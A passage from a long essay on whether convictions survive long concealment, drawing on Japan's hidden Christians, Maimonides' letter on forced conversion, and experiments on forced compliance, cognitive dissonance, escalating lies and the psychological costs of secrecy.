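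Baptism had survived best of the sacraments. The French missionaries found that many people had a sound grasp of the Trinity and the commandments, although others knew little doctrine. Villagers on Ikitsuki and on the mainland at Sotome, who had no contact with each other, recited a Lord's Prayer close to the Japanese version the mission had printed in 1600. The Ave Maria, which they had learned in Latin, was much more distorted. On Ikitsuki, its opening words, "Ave Maria gratia plena", had become "Ante Mariya karassa binno". Somewhere the word for the Eucharist, the rite of bread and wine that only a priest can perform, had turned into a similar-sounding Japanese phrase meaning "eight days seven nights".

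The hidden Christians also had their own book, which Whelan (1996) translated into English as *The beginning of heaven and earth*. In Kawai's summary, God promises Adam and Eve that they may return to Paradise after a little over four hundred years of repentance. Herod kills 44,444 children while hunting for Jesus, and God tells Jesus that he must die to save the children. This replaces the Christian teaching that Jesus died for the sins of humanity. The Trinity consists of the Father, the Son and Mary, who takes the place of the Holy Spirit. Some additions are plainly local. In one, a king learns that a flood will come when the eyes of a temple's stone guardian dogs turn red, and a child paints them red as a prank.

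The unorthodox elements in the book may not all be damage done by concealment. The oldest surviving copy dates from 1827, so nobody can compare it with an early version. Whelan said in the Honolulu Star-Bulletin's *They were converted by missionaries four centuries ago* (1996) that believers had probably mixed Buddhist and Shinto elements into their Christianity from the start. They had learned the Bible from stories told by missionaries, and even Xavier never learned Japanese. The copies Kawai describes also come from a small region where people chose not to rejoin the Catholic Church. Families whose beliefs had stayed closer to Catholicism may have been more likely to rejoin. If so, the later evidence exaggerates how much the hidden Christians as a whole had changed.

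### How beliefs change when nobody changes them

The belief that Mary was part of the Trinity could have arisen without anyone deciding on it. A child might mishear a teacher, or fill a gap with something familiar from the temple, and then faithfully teach the result to the next generation. In an open church, somebody would probably have noticed the mistake by consulting books, asking priests or meeting visitors from other parishes who had learned it differently. Hidden Christians did write some prayers down, but possessing them was dangerous, and soon nobody understood the foreign words. Their communities also had little contact with one another. Nosco adds that only members of an open society are in a position to ask why they do things, whereas an underground community may find enough meaning in the secret itself.

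Some invented figures illustrate how small losses add up. If each generation passes on 90 per cent of what it received, about 35 per cent of the original remains after ten generations. If each passes on 95 per cent, about 60 per cent remains. Over the seven generations that the hidden Christians spent underground, the figures would be about 48 and 70 per cent.

The same arithmetic shows why it helped to have leaders whose duties overlapped. If two people each learn everything and each forgets a random tenth of it, both will forget a given item only one time in a hundred. The community then keeps 99 per cent of the material in each generation and about 90 per cent after ten. Real leaders would do worse, because they would usually find the same words hard to remember.

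The figures leave out additions and don't account for some things being easier to lose than others. People who understand a prayer can tell when a word in it makes no sense, and may be able to repair it. This probably explains why the Japanese prayer lasted better than the Latin one. For the calendar, people in Sotome worked out the date of Easter each year by counting forward from the spring equinox, then counted back to find the start of Lent. A mistake one year would not carry over to the next as long as somebody remembered the rule.

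A practice can also last while its meaning changes. By the time scholars studied Ikitsuki, people there regarded the wooden tablet they drew as their fortune for the month, so they were doing in earnest what their ancestors had pretended to do. The habituation claim predicts this kind of change, though here it happened to a community over centuries. In KUNC's *Driven Underground Years Ago, Japan's Hidden Christians Maintain Faith* (2015), museum curator Shigeo Nakazono said that believers still sang the missionaries' songs much as people might have sung them in sixteenth-century Spain, but had lost much of the teaching.

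### Loss or development

The government lifted the ban in 1873, after a last round of persecution. Nosco estimates that probably no more than half of the hidden Christians rejoined the Catholic Church, while Kawai says a little more than half did. According to Harrington, about 35,000 stayed apart. If that was roughly half, there had been about 70,000 hidden Christians. The Honolulu Star-Bulletin reports that about 50,000 revealed themselves. That figure may be lower because people who meant to stay hidden had little reason to come forward.

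Those who stayed apart had several reasons. Many did not recognise the French priests, who seemed to look down on them, as successors of the missionaries their ancestors had known. Some of their leaders were reluctant to hand their followers over to strangers. The priests also asked families to remove the Buddhist and Shinto altars from their homes. Nosco thinks these altars had begun as a disguise and become objects of real devotion. But families honoured their dead at them, so those who refused to remove them may have acted more out of attachment to their relatives than out of Buddhist belief.

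The religious scholar Miyazaki Kentarō concludes that those who stayed apart can't truly count as Christians, because they had made what they inherited thoroughly Japanese. Chandler (2024) reports this verdict in *Orientalism and Monotheism in Studies of Early Japanese Christianity* and objects that scholars judge them by a standard they don't apply elsewhere. Many Western Christians also misunderstand the Trinity, yet scholars still treat Western Christianity as the genuine kind. Harrington finds the practices remarkably continuous, although she thinks the practitioners understood very little doctrine. She says the missionaries had never had much chance to stress the missing elements, such as most of the sacraments and church law.

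The disagreement is partly about what the hidden Christians valued. Some of them had lost much of their doctrine, but if they valued loyalty to what their ancestors had handed down, they had kept it extremely well. That kind of loyalty is almost impossible to lose, however, since people can be loyal to whatever they happen to receive. Their response to finding out that their beliefs had changed would be better evidence of what they valued.

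In a way, the priests' return put them to this test. Those who rejoined gave up some of their parents' customs because they wanted to believe what the Church taught. They had been mistaken about parts of its teaching, but their commitment to it had survived. Those who stayed apart thought theirs was the old religion and the priests had brought a new one. They were partly right, because the Church had also changed since 1614. But by the middle of the twentieth century many of their descendants weren't sure why their ancestors had gone into hiding, which is hard to call development. Open traditions also change a great deal, but their members can usually look up what earlier members believed and argue about whether the change was an improvement.

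### One person instead of seven generations

An official who conceals a conviction for forty years has some of the same problems. The official can't safely write the conviction down or hear it criticised, and may end up repeating "the doctrine is false" without remembering the arguments. Going over the reasons for the conviction is probably worthwhile, since a formula can last for centuries after people have stopped understanding it, as the Ave Maria did. Judging by the overlapping leaders, a friend who remembers the arguments independently may also help.

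But the official remembers holding the conviction openly, or at least forming it, and can sometimes notice that it has changed. A villager born in 1800 had never met anyone who had met a priest, and had no way of knowing which parts of the religion were mistakes. So the figures for generations can't be used to estimate how fast one person's values drift. The official also faces a danger that the villager's children, who took in errors innocently, did not, because someone who must praise a doctrine every day has a motive to start finding it reasonable.

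Concealment was also not the only reason Japan's hidden Christians drifted from Catholicism. Christians on a remote island, with no priests and Latin prayers they only half understood, might have drifted nearly as far even if the government had left them alone. And because Christians who refused to hide risked execution, a community that practiced openly would probably have passed on nothing at all.

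### Maimonides on how long to hide

Around 1165 the Jewish philosopher Moses Maimonides wrote a letter on forced conversion that tries to limit how long concealment lasts. The Almohads, who ruled Morocco and southern Spain, were making Jews declare that Muhammad was a prophet of God. A rabbi had ruled that anyone who said this had abandoned Judaism, even if they kept its commandments in secret. Maimonides, whose family had been living in Morocco, thought this ruling was wrong and cruel. (Some scholars doubt that he wrote the letter.)

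Maimonides argued that the Almohads demanded only words and knew that the Jews didn't mean them. He thought a person who chose to die rather than say the words deserved great honour, but he advised those who asked what to do to say them and live. They should keep as many commandments as possible in private and leave as soon as they could for a country where they could practise openly, even if this meant giving up their property. He did not excuse people who could leave but stayed for comfort or because they expected the Messiah to rescue them soon.

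Maimonides' advice to leave when possible is more practical than Bonhoeffer's demand that a breach be very brief, because it depends on a person's opportunities. It also deals with the problem of transmission, since a family that escapes after five years can bring up its children with books and teachers. Maimonides, though, was more worried about the commandments that people would go on breaking while they stayed. For the official, following his advice would mean applying for the transfer as soon as one came up.

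Maimonides's rule would have done little for the hidden Christians. The shogunate made leaving Japan a capital crime, so they could have followed his advice faithfully and still have hidden for more than two centuries. His reasoning may not cover them anyway, because officials made them tread on an image of Christ, which is more than saying words. He also assumed that people in hiding would want to stop as soon as it was safe, but many of the hidden Christians, after seven generations, chose to keep their religion hidden even when they could worship as they liked after 1873. Nakazono told WPSU (2015) that this was partly out of respect for their ancestors and partly because secrecy had become part of their faith.

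## Experiments on lying, concealment and attitude change

The pretence on Ikitsuki took generations to become real, and nobody knows how the same families would have changed if they had never had to pretend. Psychologists can avoid this problem by choosing at random who has to say something they don't believe. But their experiments are short, and the stakes are low because no ethics committee would let them threaten participants with serious harm.

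### A lie for one dollar or twenty

In *Cognitive Consequences of Forced Compliance*, Festinger and Carlsmith (1959) studied what happens to people's private opinions when somebody gets them to say the opposite. They had 71 male Stanford students each spend half an hour repeatedly filling and emptying a tray of twelve spools, and another half hour giving 48 pegs quarter turns.

The experimenter then told the student that the study was about expectations, and that a paid helper usually told the next participant how enjoyable the tasks were. The experimenter said that the helper had just phoned to cancel, and asked the student to take his place. Some students were offered one dollar and others twenty, a lot of money in 1959. The next participant, a young woman who secretly worked for the experimenters, mentioned that a friend had found the experiment boring. Most of the students lied outright,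 assuring her that it was very interesting.

A control group did the tasks but told nobody anything about them. Afterwards an interviewer, who seemed to be carrying out a separate survey and didn't know which group a student belonged to, asked everyone two questions that they answered on a scale from −5 to +5. The average answers were:

| Group | Students | How enjoyable the tasks were | Wish to take part in a similar experiment |
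|---|---|---|---|
| Told nobody anything | 20 | −0.45 | −0.62 |
| Lied for $1 | 20 | +1.35 | +1.20 |
| Lied for $20 | 20 | −0.05 | −0.25 |

The students who had lied for a dollar said they enjoyed the tasks more than either of the other groups did, and differences this large would rarely arise by chance. They also expressed a greater wish to come back, but the statistical evidence for that difference is weaker.

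Leon Festinger explained such results by cognitive dissonance, the discomfort people feel when two things they know don't fit together. A student knows that the tasks were dull and that he has just called them fun. A good reason for having said so eases the discomfort. Festinger and Carlsmith treat the total dissonance as depending on D / (D + C), where D stands for everything that conflicts with what the person said and C for everything that justifies it. In an invented example where D is 4, the fraction is four fifths if a dollar makes C equal to 1, but only one fifth if twenty dollars makes C equal to 16. The well-paid student therefore has little discomfort to get rid of. The student paid a dollar has more, and he can't take back the lie or persuade himself that a dollar justified it, so he decides that the tasks weren't so dull. Psychologists call this insufficient justification.

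Daryl Bem proposed a rival explanation in the 1960s that does not involve discomfort. According to his self-perception theory, people often infer their own attitudes as an observer would, from their behavior and its circumstances. An observer who hears a man praise a task for twenty dollars concludes that he wanted the money. If the man got only a dollar, the observer may conclude that he liked the task, and the man may conclude the same about himself. The theory is more plausible for weakly held opinions, such as whether turning pegs is enjoyable, than for convictions a person has thought about for years.

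The experiment was small, and Festinger and Carlsmith left eleven students out of the results, seven of them from the one-dollar group. Two of the seven had told the woman that the experiment was boring and that they were only supposed to call it fun. Another demanded her phone number so that he could explain later. Leaving out students who didn't lie or were about to own up was reasonable, but it may have made the effect look larger, because the students most troubled by the lie were probably also the least likely to decide that they had enjoyed themselves.

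### What follows for lying under threat

Festinger and Carlsmith applied the same reasoning to punishment. A threat, like a payment, can justify a lie, so opinions should change most when the threat is just strong enough to produce the lie, and change less as the threat gets worse. An official who says yes to stay out of a re-education camp has an overwhelming reason to lie, so his or her opinions should change very little. The opinions of a colleague who says yes because the superior might otherwise be slightly less friendly should change more. Bem's theory leads to the same prediction, because a yes from someone facing the camp is evidence of fear and almost nothing else.

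This would be reassuring about Bonhoeffer and Washington, who both had reason to fear for their lives, but less so about Havel's greengrocer. The pressure on him is mild, and he avoids noticing that he is afraid, so he gives up the one justification that might have protected his opinion. An official could end up in the same position after ten quiet years, saying yes out of routine and hardly ever thinking about the camp.

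The history of Eastern Europe doesn't clearly support the prediction that milder pressure produces more converts. Pressure was much milder under Brezhnev than under Stalin, yet by Gellner's account people lost their faith in communism under Brezhnev. However, people in Stalin's time also had more reason to hope that communism would work, so the comparison isn't a fair test.

### The replication of 2024

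Researchers have mostly studied this question by asking students to write essays against their own opinions, a method called induced compliance. They vary whether students feel free to refuse, rather than how much they are paid. Students who feel free to refuse have less excuse for what they wrote, so they should change their minds more.

Vaidis, Sleegers and colleagues (2024), in *A Multilab Replication of the Induced-Compliance Paradigm of Cognitive Dissonance*, ran the largest test so far, with 4,898 students in 39 laboratories across 19 countries. They based it on an experiment from 1983 that had found a huge effect with ten students in each group. In nearly all the laboratories, the students learned that their university was considering a large rise in tuition fees and that a committee wanted arguments. The experimenters divided them at random into three groups:

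- Students in the free-choice group heard that it was completely up to them whether to help, and signed a form saying so. They then wrote arguments for the fee rise.
- Students in the instructed group wrote the same kind of arguments, but the experimenter simply told them to begin.
- Students in the neutral group also had a free choice, but wrote about other matters that a future committee might look into.

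Most students had rated their support for a fee rise on a scale from 1 to 9 at least a week earlier, and they rated it again straight after writing. Support rose by an average of 1.00 point in the free-choice group and 0.97 in the instructed group, so being told to write the essay protected students' opinions no better than being asked. The difference between the groups, measured as Cohen's *d* (the gap between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores), was 0.017, with a margin of error from about −0.07 to 0.11, compared with 2.40 in the 1983 experiment.

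Writing the essay did have a modest effect, though. Support in the neutral group rose by only 0.47 points, so arguing for the fee rise added about half a point (*d* = 0.31). The students started at about 1.6 and ended at about 2.6, so on average they still firmly opposed higher fees.

People do move a little towards what they have argued for, and the best evidence no longer suggests that pressure prevents this. The comforting prediction that threats protect people from this change has lost much of its support, but it hasn't been refuted, because a polite experimenter's instruction is much milder than a threat. The instructed students rated their freedom to decline at 4.44 out of 9, compared with 6.50 in the free-choice group. Eddie and Cindy Harmon-Jones, who study dissonance, objected that the instructed students also felt free enough to experience dissonance.

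A reanalysis of the same data, *From the Illusion of Choice to Actual Control* (2024), gives this objection some support. It sorted the essay writers by how free they said they had felt, rather than by experimental group, and found that only those who reported a lot of freedom had brought their attitudes into line with their essays, as one would expect if a serious threat protects people from such change. But Sleegers, van Leeuwen and colleagues (2024), in *When Replication Fails*, point out that students with strong opinions might both feel less free when writing against them and be harder to persuade. In that case, the strength of their opinions would have protected them, rather than the feeling of being forced.

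The older literature can't settle the matter. Sleegers and colleagues collected 104 earlier experiments of this type and found an average of about 17 people per group. An experiment needs about 86 per group to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the usual size in social psychology, and none of them had that many. None had registered its plan in advance either, and without a registered plan it is easier for researchers to report only the analyses that work.

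The argument continued in 2025, when Eddie Harmon-Jones and four colleagues published "Valid replications require valid methods", a set of recommendations for laboratory experiments. Replication Index's critical reply, *Valid Replications Require Valid Methods*, adds "And Originals Don't?", which seems a fair question about experiments with ten students per group.

The essays also weren't lies. The experimenters asked for arguments on one side "whatever one's personal opinion", so nobody was pretending to support the fee rise. Unlike Festinger and Carlsmith's students, the participants in the 2024 experiment didn't deceive anyone face to face.

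### Having to make the case oneself

It is still unclear why writing the essays changed students' minds. Both groups that argued for the fee rise felt more uncomfortable and conflicted than the neutral group, and Vaidis and colleagues take this as evidence against Bem's theory, in which discomfort plays no part. But among the free-choice students who wrote those essays, the more conflicted a student felt, the less they supported the fee rise afterwards. One would expect the opposite if discomfort had caused the change. Perhaps writing against one's own interests is unpleasant, but something else changed the students' minds.

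The most obvious explanation is that people are persuaded by the arguments they invent. Somebody who has to think of three good reasons for raising fees may find one of them reasonable. Festinger and Carlsmith knew of this explanation, because Irving Janis and Bert King had already found that people who improvised a speech against their own view changed their minds more than people who read out a prepared speech or only listened to one. They tried to rule it out by recording what their students told the young woman. The students who lied for a dollar were no more persuasive or inventive than those who lied for twenty, so extra effort couldn't explain why they changed more. That is a good answer for their experiment, but it doesn't settle what caused the change in 2024, when the two groups changed equally.

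If lying changes people's attitudes through the arguments they have to think up, the danger to a concealer depends less on how often they lie than on how much thought the lying takes. Havel's greengrocer puts up a slogan that somebody else wrote and doesn't think about it. Miłosz's writers, however, had to compose their own praise for the official theory of art, and an official who trains recruits has to answer their doubts about the doctrine. This might explain why Miłosz saw people grow into their roles while so many others remained unconvinced after forty years of slogans. It also suggests that concealers who can't avoid agreeing should recite the official formula and add nothing to it.

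### Whether lying grows with practice

Aristotle's claim that people become what they repeatedly do applies to character as well as opinion. In 2016, Tali Sharot's team at University College London tested one part of it by measuring whether people's lies get bigger with repetition. Participants looked at pictures of jars holding between £15 and £35 in pennies and advised a partner how much each jar contained. The partner, who was working with the experimenters, supposedly believed that both of them gained from accurate advice. In some rounds, though, exaggerating earned the participant more at the partner's expense, while in others it benefited both of them or only the partner. The team estimated the size of each lie by comparing the advice with what the same person had said about the same jar when honesty paid best.

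Among 55 participants, lies that benefited the liar grew steadily over 60 jars, whether the partner lost or gained by them. When exaggerating would have helped the partner but cost the participant money, people didn't exaggerate. A second experiment, with 25 people, therefore included lies that helped the partner and cost the participant nothing. People told these lies, but the lies didn't reliably grow, whereas lies that helped only the liar did.

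Brain scans of 25 participants suggested a reason the lies grew. As the selfish lies went on, each pound of exaggeration produced less activity in regions linked to emotion, mainly the amygdala. A larger drop in this response from one lie to the next was followed by a larger increase in the next lie. In Scientific American's *Liar, Liar*, Sharot compares this to cheating on one's taxes, which feels bad the first time and less bad the next. This is close to Mill's worry about losing one's sensitive feeling for the truth, although amygdala activity can reflect many things besides guilt.

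Lies that helped both the liar and another person grew as much as selfish ones, while lies that helped only the other person didn't grow. Bonhoeffer lied to protect other people, but his exemption from military service helped both him and the conspiracy. The official's yes protects a conviction, and perhaps other people, but also the official's salary and freedom. Most protective deception serves the deceiver in some way, so if the finding is sound, a good cause may not be enough to stop the lies from growing.

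The finding by Sharot's team that people lie more as they go on may not be sound. Tom Johnstone, a neuroscientist outside the team, told Scientific American that the results needed repeating with more people, and later experiments have had mixed results. In *Cognitive load promotes honesty*, Reis, Pfister and Foerster (2022) had 40 people roll a die 90 times each in private and told them that reporting higher numbers would earn them more money, though everyone eventually got the same bonus. Honest reports would average 3.5. The actual averages were 3.82 in the first half and 3.70 in the second, so people lied, but if anything they lied less as they went on. Sharot's team had paid participants for one randomly chosen jar, and Reis and colleagues wondered whether promising money for every roll explained the difference. They compared the two payment methods in a second experiment and found that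 the method made no difference to how much people lied.

They also made participants remember strings of letters while they rolled. In two of their three experiments, people lied less when the strings were longer, which suggests that lying took more mental effort than telling the truth. This happened in the first experiment even though each participant reported 90 rolls. That much practice evidently doesn't make lying effortless, though years of practice might.

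*Collaborative Settings Increase Dishonesty* points in the other direction. Participants who sat face to face and could earn money together told more lies than people working alone, and more of them became dishonest as the collaboration went on. Conspirators also lie together, and each may find it easier because the others do. But unlike conspirators, these pairs had no enemy or cause and were only trying to make money.

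Published research on dishonesty generally has a poor reputation. Reis and colleagues mention several basic findings that other researchers failed to reproduce, and a statistical check of 99 articles in the field suggests that many more would fail. *How Does Less Unethical Behavior Happen*, from late 2025, nevertheless treats it as well established that small wrongs grow into larger ones, and examines whether people's satisfaction with their pay affects when this growth stops. Given the results with dice, it seems too early to assume that small wrongs do grow this way.

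Even if Sharot's team is right, the participants only told bigger lies of one kind, in one game, to one person. The habituation claim is that someone who lies to the secret police will start lying to friends. None of these experiments measured whether participants began lying to their friends afterwards.

### Secrets and hidden identities

Psychologists have also studied people who hide something about themselves in ordinary life. In *The Experience of Secrecy*, Michael Slepian, Jinseok Chun and Malia Mason (2017) analysed more than 13,000 secrets in ten studies. People spent much more time thinking about their secrets when they were alone or nobody was asking than actively hiding them from somebody. People whose minds wandered to a secret more often tended to have lower well-being, but how often they had to conceal it did not predict well-being. Thinking about a secret may therefore be harder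 on people than hiding it.

Hiding can also fail to bring the acceptance people hope for. Anna-Kaisa Newheiser and Manuela Barreto's *Hidden Costs of Hiding Stigma* (2014) reports four studies of people with an identity that others might look down on, such as a history of mental illness. They generally preferred to hide it when meeting someone new, but hiding it made them feel that they belonged less, partly because they felt inauthentic and partly because they said less about themselves overall. This resembles Bonhoeffer's complaint that he and his friends had often failed to speak openly, and it suggests that guarding one subject makes people guarded about others.

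The long-term harm from concealment seems to be real but small on average. *Sexual Orientation Concealment and Mental Health* (John Pachankis and colleagues, 2020) combined 187 studies of about 90,000 people. Those who concealed their sexual orientation more had somewhat more depression, anxiety and similar problems. The correlation was about 0.13, so differences in concealment account for less than 2 per cent of the differences in such problems. Most of these studies can't separate the effects of hiding from the effects of what makes people hide. A gay man in a hostile town has more reason to conceal his orientation and to be anxious, and he might be worse off still if his neighbours knew.

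*Internalizing the Closet* (Sedlovskaya et al., 2013) bears more directly on the worry about unity. The researchers timed people as they sorted words by whether each word described them in public or in private. Gay men who concealed their orientation at work tended to draw this distinction more readily, and people who drew it readily tended to be more distressed. Tollefsen could cite this as evidence that concealment divides a person. But someone divided in this way is in little danger of confusing the public self with the private one.

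Feeling inauthentic is therefore different from losing what one conceals. A woman who feels like a fraud whenever her colleagues talk about their husbands has not become unsure whom she loves. Her discomfort depends on knowing that what she shows them is false. In terms of the six marks, it is evidence that she still knows what she holds and still feels the breach. If she stopped feeling like a fraud, she might have grown into the role or only got used to it. Slepian's finding can be read in a similar way, since people whose minds keep returning to a secret are less happy but are not forgetting it.

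However, these studies can't show that convictions survive concealment, because most of the things people were hiding weren't convictions. A history of mental illness, for example, isn't a belief that someone could be argued out of. Many of Slepian's secrets were things people were ashamed of, such as affairs, while a dissident may be proud of a hidden view. Thinking about that view every evening might even be why the dissident still holds it.

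### Minutes and years

*When Dishonesty Becomes the Default* (2025) observes that most experiments on dishonesty look at single events. The research on attitude change has the same limitation. Vaidis and colleagues measured attitudes immediately after an essay that took at most five minutes, so nobody knows whether the extra half point lasted a week. Further essays are very unlikely to keep adding half a point each, since people soon run out of new arguments for higher fees. But an official may repeat the doctrine every working day for twenty years, and even a tiny lasting effect could then matter.

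The difference in what was at stake could matter just as much, but in the opposite direction. Students dislike higher fees, but few have built their lives around opposing them. A central conviction is tied to memories, friendships and other beliefs, which make it harder to change by acting against it. Kant thought that people who act out virtues gradually acquire them, but he was writing about manners that almost everyone already approves of. No experiment has asked people to spend years arguing against a conviction they would suffer for.

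Concealers in real life can also take precautions. Washington funded lawsuits, Havel's dissidents supported each other, and the hidden Christians said a prayer of contrition after treading on an image. The students in these experiments went straight from their essays to the questionnaire. Researchers could test such precautions fairly cheaply by asking half of the students to write down privately what they really think and why as soon as they finish an essay, then checking a month later whether their attitudes had changed less than those of the other students.
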